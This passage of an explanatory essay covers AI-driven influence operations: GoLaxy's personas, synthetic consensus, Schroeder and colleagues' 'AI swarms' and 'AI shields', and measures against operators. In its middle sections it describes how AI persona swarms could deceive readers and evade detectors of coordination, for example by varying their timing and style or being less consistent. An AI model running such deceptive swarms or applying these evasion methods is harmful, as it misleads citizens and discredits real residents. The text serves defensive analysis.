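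Operators have gaps in their data too. In its files, GoLaxy calls Western platforms "uncontrolled overseas environments", where it can't censor posts or obtain data as it might at home. Only the platforms hold the login and device records that reveal which accounts are run by the same operator. X could probably use them to establish within hours that the 400 accounts behind the heating letter posted from a few racks of phones.

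### Researchers' loss of access

Independent researchers used to make some of this evidence public. DiResta helped run the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and platform removals between 2019 and 2024. When Twitter removed a network, it often gave the posts to outside researchers, who could then follow the operation onto other platforms, check Twitter's judgment of who was behind it, and see whether anyone had paid attention. In the 2022 case, they found some Iranian activity on Reddit, which Twitter's data could not have shown.

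This cooperation collapsed soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Congressional investigators and journalists accused the researchers of helping the government censor Americans. By early 2024, X had largely left the industry's information-sharing system. Stanford's researchers later found that dozens of accounts Meta had already tied to influence operations were still active on X, including 81 linked to China.

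In late August 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, 200 of which posted about American AI and energy policy. DiResta points out that X did not say how many people had seen the posts, or what the other 199,800 accounts had done. Darren Linvill, one of the researchers behind the DCWeekly study, reconstructed part of the network from outside the company and found that it had almost no audience. Some politicians were already saying that 200,000 Chinese accounts were stirring up opposition to data centers.

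That mistake harms citizens directly. Many Americans worry about their electricity bills, and a vague announcement makes it easy to dismiss them as Chinese bots. If X removed the 400 accounts in the heating case without publishing the data, the ministry could dismiss every resident who complained about the cold in the same way. DiResta has a stake in this because her own institution lost its access, but the questions about X's announcement are still fair.

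### Synthetic consensus and AI swarms

The contractor can use 400 accounts to make the whole town look angry. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to make this much more effective. They define a swarm by five features: its accounts keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim in varied words, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. No public case clearly shows all five together, though operators already have parts of them.

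| Feature | What investigators have documented | What Schroeder and colleagues project |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identities | GoLaxy's personas each keep one device and one time zone | Accounts that settle in a community and shift its norms over long periods |
| Shared aim, varied words | Rybar's accounts posted batches of comments that ChatGPT wrote | Thousands of personas that change their story together |
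| Adaptation | Operators reword hashtags and replace blocked websites | Millions of small tests, with the winning versions spreading at machine speed |
| Little human oversight | GoLaxy is experimenting, but most Chinese systems still depend on human operators | Accounts that run day and night almost unattended |
| Several platforms | Common in existing operations | The same, with far less labour |

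Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank posts and earn money. At the $74 a day given in the earlier table, model prices seem unlikely to prevent a swarm of 1,000 accounts. It will be harder to keep the accounts from being noticed and removed, and to get anyone to read their posts.

Synthetic consensus works because people reasonably treat many independent voices as better evidence than one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that most of the town opposes sending arms to the neighbour at war. The reader sees 20 angry comments and considers each one 1.2 times as likely to appear if most of the town is opposed as if it isn't. If the comments are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 1.2^20, or about 38, and the probability goes from 10% to 81%. If one resident wrote all 20, the probability should rise only to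 about 12%. If a contractor would have posted them whatever the town thought, it should stay at 10%.

Checking the comments one at a time cannot correct this error. One comment reads "Families should not freeze", which is an opinion. Another reads "My mother's flat is already cold", which nobody online can disprove. A real resident could have written either comment, so a checker that receives only the text must give the same verdict whether or not the author is a real resident. 400 checks could therefore produce 400 clean, defensible results, because the deception is in the relationship between the accounts, which is not visible in any single post.

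Detectors of coordination compare accounts and look for behavior too similar to be chance, such as posting at the same times or sharing links in the same order. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to vary their timing and style, and eventually to imitate the statistical pattern of a real protest. Olejnik is more hopeful because AI personas hold their assigned views very consistently, which could give them away. When other accounts argued with them, the personas became more committed and produced more extreme content, while many real people would presumably lose interest. However, an operator could instruct its personas to be less consistent.

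### AI shields and honest swarms

The AI shields that Schroeder and colleagues propose would show readers the result of such a comparison by labelling posts that probably come from a swarm. Calculating the label scores on the user's own device would keep what they read private. Users' anonymous feedback could also go into a public early-warning system.

A shield would address the right problem in the heating case, unlike an AI checker. But a score worked out on a phone from one person's feed would rest on little evidence, so the platform would still need to supply the comparison between accounts. A shield could also mislabel real people. A photographer whose picture is wrongly labelled AI-generated can post the original, but a pensioner whose complaint about the cold is labelled "likely swarm" has no obvious way to prove they exist. Schroeder and colleagues warn that false accusations of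 being a bot can be used to discredit people. And because shields would be optional, their coverage would be low, as it is for other tools that people must switch on.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that answering 400 angry AI-run neighbours with 400 calm ones, who point out that the ministry denies the letter, wouldn't restore the balance. Platforms tend to reward posts that provoke fear or outrage, so the calm accounts' posts would spread less. Honest groups also can't impersonate people or exploit their biases without ceasing to be honest.

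A reasonable objection to this argument is that an openly labelled agent with accurate information might lose very little by being honest. In the experiments described earlier, telling people that a message came from an AI hardly reduced its effect, and the most persuasive chatbots relied on large numbers of factual claims. A labelled agent could also speak for a ministry or newspaper that readers already trust, and Simon and Altay argue that a trusted source matters more than a polished fake. Schroeder and colleagues accept a limited version of this idea, in which clearly marked agents respond only to verified manipulation, under independent oversight. They consider it perhaps the most dangerous of their proposals, because a government could use such agents to drown out its critics.

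The objection holds for correcting the letter but not for restoring an accurate picture of local opinion. Readers would learn nothing about what the town thinks from four hundred labelled agents, and if the agents were unlabelled, they would add a second fake consensus to the first.

### Measures that act on the operator

Since the missing evidence is about accounts, platforms and governments can do things that a reader can't.

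When AI companies ban an operator, they reveal how the operation works, and much of the evidence on AI propaganda became public this way. Bans are less effective at stopping operators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an operation Anthropic exposed on its own models that year was linked to an actor OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI made the connection through Anthropic's report, so the companies benefit from sharing findings. But no company can ban CopyCop from a model it runs on its own computers. Olejnik concludes that defenders should concentrate on detecting campaigns and their infrastructure rather than on restricting access to models.

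There is better evidence for removing networks. GoLaxy's move from bulk posting to slow, careful imitation suggests that detection raised its costs, which Schroeder and colleagues think should be the aim of technical defenses. But this evidence comes from one company's files, and the surviving accounts may be harder to find. Removal also works one platform at a time, as with the 81 accounts that Meta had identified on X.

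Platforms could make accounts more expensive or harder to get instead of looking for bad ones. Schroeder and colleagues suggest small subscription fees and cryptographic checks that confirm a user is a real person without revealing their identity. A fee of one dollar per account would raise the contractor's bill for comments from 5 cents to more than $400. A state could easily pay that for 400 accounts, but 200,000 would be a noticeable expense, and payments leave records. These measures have serious drawbacks. Many people have no identity documents, dissidents may need to stay anonymous, and operators can hijack verified accounts.

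Action against suppliers targets the companies that sell fake accounts and engagement. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms stop paying for swarm-driven content and publish audited figures on bot traffic. This might hurt sellers who depend on advertising or private customers. It would do less to the Chinese firms Ohlberg describes, which sell mainly to thousands of government offices at home. Since 2016 a central directive has required those offices to respond quickly to public criticism, and many companies compete to supply them, so if one fails, its customers can go to another. Ohlberg does recommend that Western universities avoid research partnerships that would help such firms, noting that several grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

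GoLaxy's domestic income probably also limits the effect of sanctions, since a European asset freeze would affect the company only if it had assets there. Sanctions can still cut a front organisation off from Western banks and partners, but they don't remove what it has published. AI models kept citing the Foundation to Battle Injustice, the fake Russian human rights group, while it was under EU sanctions.

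Governments can also fund people to find influence operations, and the United States has cut much of this work. It abolished the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, and the Stanford Internet Observatory closed under political pressure. Nextgov/FCW's *Inside America's next information war* reports that the administration has scaled back the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and moved the functions of the intelligence agencies' Foreign Malign Influence Center to other offices. The intelligence director's office argues that the center duplicated other work and infringed Americans' rights when it dealt with social media companies. The office says the country's ability to counter foreign influence has never been stronger, but has given no figures for outsiders to judge by.

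The censorship charge is a fair concern because a government that can get posts removed could misuse that power. In August 2026 a State Department official published files meant to prove the charge. In *The "GEC Files" Don't Show a Censorship Operation*, DiResta (2026) responds that during the 2020 election the Global Engagement Center sent 15 tips to a research group that DiResta helped lead. Thirteen named a foreign state outlet or proxy, the group raised nine with technology companies, and none included a request to remove anything. DiResta is defending their own work, but the records have been public since 2023, so anyone can check the counts. Five days after the files appeared, a State Department contractor advertised for someone to analyse foreign propaganda and map bot networks.

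### Tasks that citizens' tools could feed

Citizens can't ban an operator or inspect its devices, but they can report what they see. Deric Palmer, a former US Army investigator, told Nextgov/FCW that platforms still rely largely on users to report fake accounts. His team of three dealt with 242,000 accounts impersonating officials in a single year, with contractors automating much of the search. An AI assistant on a reader's phone could do a little of the same work by noting an account's age, posting times and links, and drafting a report.

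Such reports would be more useful if people pooled them, and even a few volunteers could then contribute far more to detection than to direct protection. Suppose that for one in every thousand exposures to the heating letter, the reader's browser tool sends researchers a copy of the post and its comments. That gives 200 copies. If each shows five of the contractor's 400 comments, chosen at random, the researchers will see about 92% of the accounts at least once. A tool that protected individual readers, with the same 0.1% coverage and a tool effect of 0.5, would reduce the letter's influence by only 0.05%.

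In practice, platforms show popular comments to everyone, so the copies would overlap and reveal fewer accounts. The list would also include real residents, and only the platform could check which accounts share a device. Researchers could at least ask the platform a specific question, and publish the question if it doesn't reply.

Platforms also have to act on the reports. They took no detectable action on 65% of the links that DiResta's group reported in 2020, labelled 21% and removed 13%. Those reports came from trained analysts with contacts at the companies, so platforms will probably act on ordinary users' reports less often. People running influence operations can file reports too, and Ohlberg notes that Chinese networks already use mass reporting to get critics' posts taken down. If a platform went by the number of complaints, someone with 400 fake accounts could file 400 of them,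 so it would do better to judge the evidence attached to each one.
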